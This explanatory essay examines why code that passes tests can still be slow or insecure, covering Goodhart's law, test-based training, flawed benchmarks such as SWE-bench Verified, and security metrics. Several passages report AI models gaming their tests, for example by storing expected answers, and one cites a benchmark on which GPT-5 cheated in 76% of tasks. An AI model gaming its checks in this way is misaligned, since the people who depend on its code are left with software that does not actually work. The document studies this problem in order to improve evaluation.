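# Why code that passes its tests can still be slow, insecure or unreadable, and how to train and judge for more than correctness

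## What a test suite checks, and four programs that pass it

Language models learn to write computer programs partly from tests. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected outputs. A computer runs the program on each input and compares the result with the expected output. Programmers have long used test suites to find mistakes in their own work, and AI developers now also use the results as a score for comparing and training models. A machine can compute this score without a human reading any code, but the score depends only on what the program outputs for the chosen inputs. The people who use and maintain software also care about how fast it runs, whether an attacker can misuse it, and whether a colleague can read it. A property that matters to them but doesn't affect the score is an unmeasured quality.

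The pass rate on a test suite is therefore a proxy, a measure that people optimise in place of what they want. Many people use it because it is a fairly good proxy, and its defects only become clear when you examine what a suite can and cannot establish.

### What a finite suite can establish

SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain of possible inputs. Even a finite domain can be far too large to test in full. A function that takes a single name of at most 15 lower-case letters has about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a million of them every second would need about 55 million years to try them all.

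The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if there are few enough of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's well-known conclusion that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none remain is therefore slightly too strong. When there are too many inputs for that, passing tests establish only that the function is correct for the inputs tried.

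*CodeRL*, a 2022 paper by Le, Wang and colleagues on training models with tests, includes a sample task to find the length of a string's longest substring that is not a palindrome (a palindrome reads the same in both directions). It shows three cases. The string "hannah" should give 5, "wuffuw" should give 5, and "iiiiiii" should give 0. A program that returns 0 if all the letters are the same, and the length minus one otherwise, passes all three. But it is wrong for every string that is not a palindrome, such as "ab", where it returns 1 instead of 2. The three cases do not expose the error because all three strings are palindromes.

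One more test would catch this program, but any correct program can be changed in a similar way, by adding a line that returns a wrong answer for a single input the suite omits. The altered program still passes. If the domain is infinite, the suite omits infinitely many inputs, so infinitely many programs that behave differently from one another all pass. Adding tests rules out some of them but still leaves infinitely many.

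A test suite that checks only outputs also can't detect differences in efficiency, whatever inputs it uses. The correct solution that Le and colleagues print for the palindrome task builds every substring and compares each one with its reverse, so the work grows roughly with the cube of the string's length. Checking only whether the whole string is a palindrome and whether all its letters are the same would give the same answers with far less work. Even a suite containing every possible string would not distinguish the two solutions, since their outputs never differ. The tester would have to measure something else, such as running time.

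Software engineers can measure how thorough a suite is. Code coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests execute. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants, versions of the program with small faults planted in them, that the suite catches. SWEBOK treats coverage and similar measures as useful for deciding when to stop testing, but not sufficient on their own. Coverage and mutation scores both help with the first gap much more than with the second. A mutant that gives the same outputs but runs slower will pass any suite that checks only outputs.

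### Four programs with the same score

Suppose that a shop needs a function in the programming language C that matches customer names against order records in a database. The suite for this function has five tests. No test involves more than 100 records, every name is shorter than 16 characters, and the names contain only letters and spaces. A model produces four programs:

1. Program 1 uses a hash table, which computes from each name where to find its entry, and a parameterised query, which sends the name to the database separately from the command.
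2. Program 2 compares every name with every record.
3. Program 3 pastes the name into the text of the query.
4. Program 4 does its matching in inline assembly, meaning processor instructions that sit directly inside the C code.

Programs 2, 3 and 4 each differ from Program 1 only in the way described. All four pass all five tests, so they are equally good by the standard of this suite.

### How passing became a training signal

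Developers first trained code models to imitate programs that people had written. Training adjusted the model to give a higher probability to each successive token (a word or fragment of a word) of such a program, given a description of the problem. Le and colleagues identify two problems with this method. A model that has only ever continued human text accumulates errors when it has to continue its own, and resemblance to a reference program is a poor guide to whether a program works. Earlier studies that they cite found very low correlation between the two. One wrong token can break a program that otherwise matches the reference, and a correct program may share almost no tokens with it. Developers adopted tests as a better proxy than resemblance, and any criticism of test-based training should take that into account.

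Test-based reinforcement learning uses test results to train a model. The model samples several programs for a problem, and the training system runs each one on the tests to calculate a reward, the number that training tries to increase. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the model's parameters to make programs with a high reward more probable, and repeats the process with another problem. In the system of Le and colleagues, a second neural network learns to predict whether a program will pass, which gives the model feedback on individual tokens as well as on the finished program.

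Later methods often drop the second network and compare programs within a group. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes these updates as normalising rewards over the programs sampled for a problem. Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. The passing programs are 0.75 above the average and the failing ones 0.25 below it, so the update makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. In practice, the method may also rescale these differences.

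Now suppose the group consists of the four programs for the shop. Each has a reward of 1, so the average is 1 and every difference from it is zero. The update contains no information about which program is preferable. This is the second gap again, now in training, because a reward that depends only on the test suite cannot distinguish between programs with the same test results.

People who design rewards already know this. Masud and colleagues list correctness, security, efficiency and readability as competing goals, and observe that existing approaches typically optimise only some of them. They still recommend running the program as the main source of reward wherever tests are available. A test gives the same result each time and does not depend on another model's scores, which may drift. Their recommendation seems right for correctness, but adding the other goals to the reward is a separate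 design problem.

The same test results are also used to measure how good a model is. The usual figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves when it gets one attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. On APPS, a collection of programming problems that includes competition-level ones, Le and colleagues reported slightly more than 2% for pass@1, 6% for pass@5 and 20% for pass@1000. Models have improved enormously since then, but the gap between pass@1 and pass@1000 shows that the model could solve many tasks on which it usually failed.

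This makes best-of-n sampling attractive, which means drawing n programs and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest. Pass@k counts a success if any of the k sampled programs passes, but best-of-n has to pick one, so the result can only be as good as the scorer. One common scorer is the few example tests in the problem statement, which earlier work described by Le and colleagues used to filter and rank candidate programs. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but it is still optimisation against a score. With the five tests as scorer, the shop's four programs tie for first place, so something unrelated to their quality, such as the order in which the model wrote them, decides which one the shop gets.

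### Tests that reject good programs

In the errors described so far, a suite passes a program that it should fail. Suites also fail programs that do exactly what the task asked, and there are figures on this from a widely used benchmark.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from real code changes to 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the model's change has broken nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models.

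In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

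The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a particular implementation detail. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used a different name failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One such task described a missing root in a mathematical function. The original fix had addressed three issues and the tests covered all three, so models that fixed only the described issue failed on the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

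The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. The auditors picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where broken tests are probably more common than in the benchmark as a whole. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is a lower bound for the full set, since the auditors did not check 362 of the problems. Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark that experts had already cleaned once, and whose best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months.

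A test that rejects correct work also changes what a pass means. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and approximately which software version had introduced it, apparently from memory of the public release notes. For a problem like this, a pass is better evidence that the model has seen the project's history than that it can program. Using the same test in training would reward recall or lucky guesses and withhold reward from honest solutions.

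OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace the benchmark, but according to NeuronFeed, a news site, the company later found faults that break about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people optimise it, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who describes its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each country tended to adopt the measure of money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that had become targets. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed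 upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some support came later from a comparison of developed economies, cited in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1986), in which the targeted measure behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart has since helped apply the idea to computing in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) separates four forms of the law that tend to appear at different strengths of optimisation. For generated code the measure is the pass rate and the goal is good software. A careful programmer whose code passes five tests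 has usually thought about slow queries and hostile input as well, so the pass suggests that the rest of the code is sound. A pass may not suggest this when the code comes from a model trained on the pass rate alone.

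## When training on tests harms speed and security, and when it leaves them to chance

Training a model on test results can lower the speed and security of its programs, raise them, or leave them unchanged. The effect depends on how these qualities are connected to the score.

The simplest connection is indifference, where the score doesn't depend on the quality and improving the score doesn't use up anything the quality needs. For example, Programs 1 and 3 for the shop earn the same reward and need about the same amount of code, so the model follows habits from its earlier training. If most of the database code it learned from used parameterised queries, most of its programs will avoid the flaw in Program 3.

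Correctness competes with another quality when both need the same limited resource. For instance, a model may be able to write only a limited number of tokens before it submits a program. If it uses them all to check unusual inputs, it has none left for finding a faster algorithm. A reward for passing tests then encourages the model to use tokens on correctness that it could have used to make the program faster.

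Exploitation occurs when training produces programs that score well because of a weakness in the scoring. For example, a program can pass without solving the task by storing the test inputs and their expected answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark built to detect exploitation, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Exploitation damages correctness as well as the qualities that the tests don't measure.

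### Whether a slow but correct program is an instance of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. That relationship holds across many programs, so one slow program that passes its tests can't show that it has collapsed. It shows only that passing tests doesn't guarantee speed, which was already true before any model was trained on them. If the share of a model's passing programs that were fast fell from, say, 60% before training on tests to 30% afterwards, that would be evidence of a Goodhart effect.

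By this definition, competition and exploitation can both produce Goodhart effects, but indifference alone does not. The definition of "Goodharting" in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also excludes indifference, because it covers only cases where the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation increases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) includes a weak form in which further optimisation is merely useless for the goal, which describes indifference well.

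Each case needs a different remedy. If training on tests leaves speed to chance, a developer can add a measure of speed to the score without giving up correctness. If two qualities compete, the developer has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. If the model exploits flaws in the score, the developer has to repair the score.

### Filtering a pool of 100 programs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task, 40 pass the tests, and 10 of those 40 are also fast and secure. Choosing at random from the programs that pass, instead of from all 100, raises the chance of getting one that is correct, fast and secure from 10% to 25%. Filtering out programs that give wrong answers helps, but the user still has a 75% chance of getting one that is slow, insecure or both.

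Drawing more programs barely changes this. If every new program has the same chances, best-of-n sampling with the tests as scorer returns a program that is good in all three respects with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ). That is 10% for one program, 22% for four and just under the limit of 25% for 16. A scorer that also checked speed and security would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for four programs and 81% for 16.

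Whether the filter changes the share of fast and secure programs depends on how many of the 60 failing programs are fast and secure, which these figures don't include. If 15 are, the share is 25% among both passing and failing programs, so filtering doesn't change it. If only 6 are, filtering raises the share from 16% to 25%. If 30 are, filtering lowers it from 40% to 25%. A rise is plausible if the same carelessness causes wrong answers and unsafe queries. A fall is plausible if simple, slow methods are easier to get right. Evaluators can't distinguish these possibilities by examining only the passing programs.

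In an idealised version of training on tests, each update multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the ratio of safe to unsafe programs among them stays the same. Real updates change parameters that affect all of the model's programs, so the ratio may drift in either direction even though safe and unsafe programs that pass earn the same reward.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law in code

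Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between a proxy and a goal can break down.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs for a hard task are correct, and that a weak test suite also passes 1% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 programs, about 10 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones pass, so a passing program has only a 50% chance of being correct. On an easier task where 500 of the 1,000 are correct, only about 5 incorrect ones pass, and the chance is 99%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian estimate, which lowers expectations to allow for the noise, can at least remove the predictable disappointment.

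In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Suppose the shop scores programs by their running time on 100 records. Ordinary programs that are fast on 100 records are usually fast on a million. But a hash table takes time to set up, so the fastest program on 100 records may be a finely tuned version of Program 2, which compares every name with every record. On large inputs, it would be much slower than a program that uses a hash table.

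Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy but the goal doesn't improve, because the two were correlated for some reason other than the proxy causing the goal. Careful programmers tend to write code that both passes tests and resists attack, but rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't necessarily make it careful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the cruder example of a teacher who changes the grades. A developer can similarly raise the pass rate by turning off the tests that fail.

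Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A model that stores the expected answers in its program responds similarly to an incentive, and this doesn't require any wish to deceive. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a search through a large enough space of candidates will find some that behave like adversaries.

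Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial effects to appear in roughly that order as optimisation gets stronger. If they are right, a score that worked well for choosing among four programs may still fail as the reward in a long training run.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models competition between attributes mathematically. It describes a state of the world by L attributes, and the user's utility U increases with each of them. For a program, the attributes might be correctness, speed and security, so L is 3. Only combinations with C ≤ 0 are possible, and C also increases with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a lower bound. The score depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it strictly increases with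 each of those.

Under these assumptions, if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute that the score omits is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose security were still above its lower bound. The optimiser could reduce security slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase correctness. The score would rise, since it depends on correctness but not on security, so the state could not have been final. The argument holds however much the user values security, and whichever algorithm does the optimising.

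If an attribute's lower bound is tolerable, the extra correctness may be worth letting the attribute fall that far. A second theorem covers problems in which the loss outweighs the gain. In these problems, any change that goes far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user. For any chosen level of utility, optimisation then ends at or below that level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. One condition that helps to guarantee this is diminishing returns, where the benefit of an attribute per unit of the resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases.

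A small example shows how the harm builds up. Suppose a developer has 12 hours to divide among correctness, speed and security. The level of each quality is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the last. The program's value is the sum of the three levels. After spending 4 hours on speed and 4 on security, the developer has 4 hours left and starts to maximise a score that measures only correctness.

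| Hours on correctness, speed, security | Score | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The program's value rises as long as there are unused hours. After that, each additional hour on correctness comes from speed or security. The score keeps rising while the program's value falls, eventually below where it started.

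The assumption most likely to fail for code is that the score strictly increases with correctness. On a single task, the score stops rising once every test passes. If 4 hours are enough to pass, moving a fifth hour from security to correctness doesn't raise the score, and the theorem no longer predicts that an optimiser will move it. However, a training run covers many tasks, and the average pass rate can rise as long as some of them remain unsolved. The theorem therefore applies better to training on hard tasks than to training on tasks the model already solves.

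It's also unclear how much correctness, speed and security draw on a shared resource. Giving up the parameterised query in Program 1 would free almost no resources for correctness. The theorem also holds the limit fixed, whereas a more capable model can achieve more with the same number of tokens, as if the developer had been given extra hours. A developer who spends 40 of 48 hours on correctness, 4 on speed and 4 on security produces as much speed and security as one who splits 12 hours evenly.

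Tests can also accidentally measure a quality they weren't written to check. If the shop's suite included the name O'Brien, Program 3 would probably fail, because the database would read the apostrophe as the end of the name. A test meant to check correctness would then catch a security flaw.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user can avoid the harm by updating the score at regular intervals. Each new score should cover the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value. Once the developer in the example has spent 10 hours on correctness and 1 hour each on speed and security, a little more time on speed or security is worth about three times as much as the same time on correctness, so the score should switch to those two. The method is guaranteed to work only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the updates to keep up.

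### Rare but large errors in the score

The budget example assumes that the score measures correctness perfectly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study scores that contain errors. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, the amount by which the score overstates the goal. They mostly assume that ξ is independent of G, and ask whether M and G remain correlated among the candidates with the highest scores.

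The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values falls off. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, its tail is light, and huge errors are so rare that the correlation among the top candidates falls to zero extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law, its tail is heavy, and huge errors are much more common, so the highest scores may come mainly from error. If this tail is heavier than that of the goal, the correlation can become negative, so that further optimisation does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, and they call a correlation near zero the weak form.

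For heavier tails, they also give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the score and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, narrowing the choice to less than about the top half of candidates may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely choosing from the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 sampling does, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

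Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal and define the cases mainly by the goal's expected value. In the benign case the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum, in the weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. "Strong" therefore means something different in each paper. Confusingly, Majka and El-Mhamdi also introduce the discrepancy as G = M + ξ but state their results for M = G + ξ, which reverses its sign.

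In the benign case of the latter formula, the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, with variances of, say, 4 and 1. Candidates that score above a high threshold m then have an expected goal of about 0.8m. Raising the threshold keeps improving the expected goal, even though small score differences among the selected candidates become less and less informative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the expected goal by 100 if b is 3, and by 1,000 if b is 4. A lighter tail does more harm here, whereas it does less harm when the errors are independent of the goal. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing both the tail and where the errors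 occur.

A pass-or-fail score limits how far selection can go. The tests can narrow the pool of 100 programs to the 40 that pass, but no further. A score based on running time has no such limit. A program that appears to be a thousand times faster than the others may use a brilliant algorithm, but the timing may also be faulty, or the model may have gamed the score, as models have been known to do. Security resembles the strong case in that a pass can overstate a program's value by an enormous amount. Most passing programs may cause no loss, but one that exposes a customer database can cost more than the others earn. In that program, a large discrepancy goes with a low value.

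Researchers disagree about how often optimisation turns harmful in practice. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because developers are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome and can't tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. The second point is a good reason for caution, but ignorance about the errors doesn't make the strong form probable.

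Karwowski and colleagues optimised agents in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, using proxy rewards at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure can't be applied to code, but it shows that optimising an imperfect proxy often causes no such fall.

A developer who doesn't know the tail can also optimise less. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilisation, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted set of candidates instead of taking the top one. If the score is off by c on average across the set, the expected overstatement of the pick is at most c/f. On a scale from 0 to 1 with an average error of 0.01, picking from the top tenth limits the expected overstatement to 0.1, but picking from the top hundredth limits it only to 1, the largest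 overstatement possible on that scale.

### Speed and security in thirteen current models

If training on tests generally made code more correct but worse in other ways, one might expect the models that pass the most tests to write the slowest and least secure code. Kadam's review, which runs to October 2026, includes new measurements of thirteen current models, from leading closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to much weaker open ones. Kadam compared several measures of quality with each model's capability, measured by pass@1 on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which the models could not have seen in training.

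| Quality | Measure | Correlation with pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | CWEval: share of programs that work and are secure | 0.95 |
| Security | BaxBench: share of server programs that work and resist attacks | 0.97 |
| Security | Warnings per thousand lines (fewer is better) | −0.97 |
| Maintainability | Warnings per thousand lines (fewer is better) | −0.96 |
| Maintainability | Rating by another language model | 0.90 |
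| Speed | EvalPerf: based on the number of processor instructions | 0.22 |
| Speed | Mercury: based on running time relative to other solutions | 0.15 |

Security and maintainability rose almost in step with capability, while speed hardly followed it. The security result is evidence against a simple trade-off in which every gain in correctness reduces security. It doesn't refute Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since stronger models may have more resources to divide between the two, like the developer with 48 hours. The speed result is what we would expect if training on tests left speed to chance, but thirteen models are too few to rule out a real connection. If they were independent samples, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.22 between capability and speed would run from about −0.38 to 0.69.

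Part of the rise in security scores arises because two of the benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench, give no credit to programs that don't work. If 60% of each model's working programs are secure, but one model's programs work 50% of the time and another's 80%, the first model scores 30% and the second 48%. The decline in security warnings isn't tied to correctness in this way, so it is better evidence that the code became safer, as far as one can trust the tool that issues the warnings.

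The speed result also depends on the kind of task. Scores on GSO and SWE-fficiency, which ask a model to make existing software projects faster, had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with pass@1 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger programming tasks. A likely explanation is that stronger models are better at optimising code when asked but don't do it by default. If so, slow code is more likely to come from a habit that the reward didn't affect than from a lack of ability.

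The strongest models still write a lot of insecure code. On SusVibes, a benchmark in which models work on whole software projects, every leading model passed the functional tests on a larger share of tasks than the security tests, by 38 to 44 percentage points.

None of this isolates the effect of training on tests. The thirteen models differ in size and training data, among other things, and their developers may have trained some of them to write secure code. Security could have improved because of test-based training, in spite of it, or for unrelated reasons. To isolate the effect, a developer could train one copy of a model with test rewards alone and another for the same number of steps with a reward that also covers speed and security. The developer would then compare both copies with the original on the same tasks, measuring how many programs pass and how fast and secure the passing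 ones are.

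## Measuring whether a passing program is secure

An ordinary test suite samples the inputs that a programmer expects. If a program goes wrong on one input in a billion, its honest users will probably never notice, and a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. But an attacker who works out which input triggers the fault can send it every time, so its rarity offers no protection. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) defines functional correctness by intended inputs and outputs, but security by confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack. For an online shop, this means that customers' orders stay private, nobody tampers with them, and the site keeps running.

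Comparing outputs may not reveal a flaw even when the tester tries the right hostile input. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows two programs that both return nothing and exit normally when the user supplies a forbidden file path. One tries to open the file before failing, while the other rejects the path first. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an AI model wrote for the web framework Django. It gave correct answers but skipped a dummy calculation that keeps all replies equally slow, so an attacker who timed the replies could learn which usernames existed.

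### How pasted text changes a query

Program 3 for the shop builds its database query by pasting the customer's name between two apostrophes. For Anna Lee, the database receives this text:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Anna Lee'`

The database relies only on punctuation to find where the name starts and ends. The name O'Brien makes the query fail because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and can't interpret the remaining letters as part of a command. An attacker can enter a name with valid query code after the apostrophe, such as an alternative condition that is true of every record, which makes the database return every customer's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. The shop's five tests can't reveal the problem because the names they use contain only letters and spaces.

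Program 1 sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command without using the name, which arrives separately, and then only compares the name with the stored names. An apostrophe in the name is just another character, so O'Brien's orders come back correctly and the attacker's text matches no stored name. This is more dependable than deleting dangerous characters from the name, which works only if the programmer has thought of all of them.

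A parameterised query doesn't restrict who can use it, though. If any visitor can type "Anna Lee" and read her orders, Program 1 may have a security flaw too. That depends on who is allowed to see her orders, a rule that appears in neither the code nor the five tests.

### Four ways to look for flaws

A static analyser looks for faults in program text without running it. It might catch the flaw in Program 3 by tracing the customer's name from the web page into the query. Analysers take little effort to run and can check code that nobody knows how to run, but they miss any flaw that doesn't match their rules. The researchers who built SecurityEval, an early set of security-related programming tasks, checked code from the assistant GitHub Copilot both with the analyser CodeQL and by hand. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL found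 the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Even if all of CodeQL's findings were right, it missed three out of four flawed programs.

Kadam collects other comparisons, which are no more reassuring. CodeQL detected 27 of 120 manually confirmed vulnerabilities in Java. On one collection of generated code, it flagged between 9.1% and 17% of programs, while another analyser, Bandit, flagged between 28% and 46%. A C and C++ analyser warned about 52% of the code changes that contributed to real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant. If a model's code triggers fewer warnings, it may be safer, or it may just not match the analyser's rules.

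The second method is to run the program on a hostile input and see whether it fails. If the test is sound, a failure is direct evidence of a flaw, but a pass covers only the attacks the tester tried. The tests can also be bad. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing collection whose security tests often inspected the program's text instead of its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass by including particular comments. Security experts rewrote the tests and checked them on a vulnerable and a repaired version of each project. The functional tests had to pass on both versions, and the security tests only on the repaired one. The researchers also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed the security tests.

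Human reviewers can notice flaws that no rule or test anticipates, but their time is expensive. It's also hard to know how often they are wrong, because studies of other methods usually treat human judgement as the correct answer. People are unreliable judges of their own code. In a user study that Kadam cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than participants without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

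A language model can do some of the reviewing. Patir and colleagues gave one the code, the attack, a record of the run and the outcome that the attack must not achieve. Human labels agreed with about 91% of the passes the model reported, and the model recognised about 89% of the passes in the human labels. Its accuracy was lowest on SQL and code injection, although there were only five or six cases of each. Judging its own work is harder for a model. Siddiq and colleagues collected 36,000 programs from three models, asked the models for the probability that each program was secure, and found them generally overconfident. Neural networks trained to detect vulnerabilities, sometimes for use as a reward, also make mistakes.

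The fourth method, formal verification, uses mathematics to check whether a stated property holds for every input the analysis covers. It can therefore prove that a particular kind of flaw is absent, which testing normally can't. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study that applied it to 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable. However, somebody has to state the property. "Never read past the end of an array" applies to every program, but "customers may see only their own orders" is specific to the shop, and proving the first doesn't establish the second. For large programs, the verifier may also run out of time or memory before proving either.

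### Scoring function and security on the same program

An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a model rewarded only for security can earn full marks by writing nothing useful. Reporting function and security separately doesn't show how many programs meet both standards. If 80% of a model's programs work and 75% are secure, the share that meets both could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend *SafeCoder*, a method for fine-tuning models on secure code, to developers because it preserves functionality. But *CWEval* (2025), which introduced a benchmark that tests the same program for function and security, reports that a SafeCoder model wrote far fewer programs that were both functional and secure than the original model did. Kadam cites a broader evaluation in which many techniques for secure code reduced combined performance on function and security by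 more than half.

Santos de Moura and colleagues use two measures that avoid this error, both from an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues. Suppose that a model writes n programs, of which p work and b both work and pass the security tests. Then:

- functionality-security gap = (p − b) / n
- conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

If 80 of 100 samples work and 60 of those also pass the security tests, the gap is 20/100 = 0.20, the share of all samples that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is 20/80 = 0.25, so a user who keeps only working programs gets an insecure one a quarter of the time.

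The gap and the vulnerability rate can move differently. A model that writes 80 working programs out of 100, 60 of them secure, has a gap of 0.20 and a vulnerability rate of 25%. A weaker model with 40 working programs, 30 of them secure, has a gap of only 0.10 but the same vulnerability rate. A better model with 95 working programs, 75 of them secure, has a gap of 0.20, like the first model, but a vulnerability rate of 21%.

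For k attempts at a task, the gap is the chance that at least one program works minus the chance that at least one both works and is secure. If p of n programs work and b of those are also secure, the gap is [C(n − b, k) − C(n − p, k)] / C(n, k), averaged over tasks, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. In the example, the gap falls from 0.20 for one attempt to 0.12 for two. It is zero at 50 attempts because only 40 of the 100 programs are insecure or don't work, so any 50 include at least one that is secure and works. If none of the 80 working programs were secure, the gap at 50 attempts would be 1. A large gap at many attempts therefore points to tasks on which a model almost never finds a secure solution. Even when the gap is small, the user still has to identify a secure program among the 50.

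### Thirty-two models on the same 119 functions

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to compare 32 models from seven families. The Google and OpenAI models are closed, while those from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team have published parameters. The researchers tested three successive flagship releases from each family and, where available, smaller versions.

CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, which cover 31 types of weakness. The model receives the beginning of a source file and a comment that describes what a function should do but doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

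With one attempt, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest flagship was more likely than the oldest to write a working, secure program. Every family narrowed its gap significantly at either one or 50 attempts, but none closed it.

Google's gap at one attempt barely changed between the first and third releases. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much. But the published figures imply that the conditional vulnerability rate fell from roughly 45% to 30%, an improvement the gap doesn't show.

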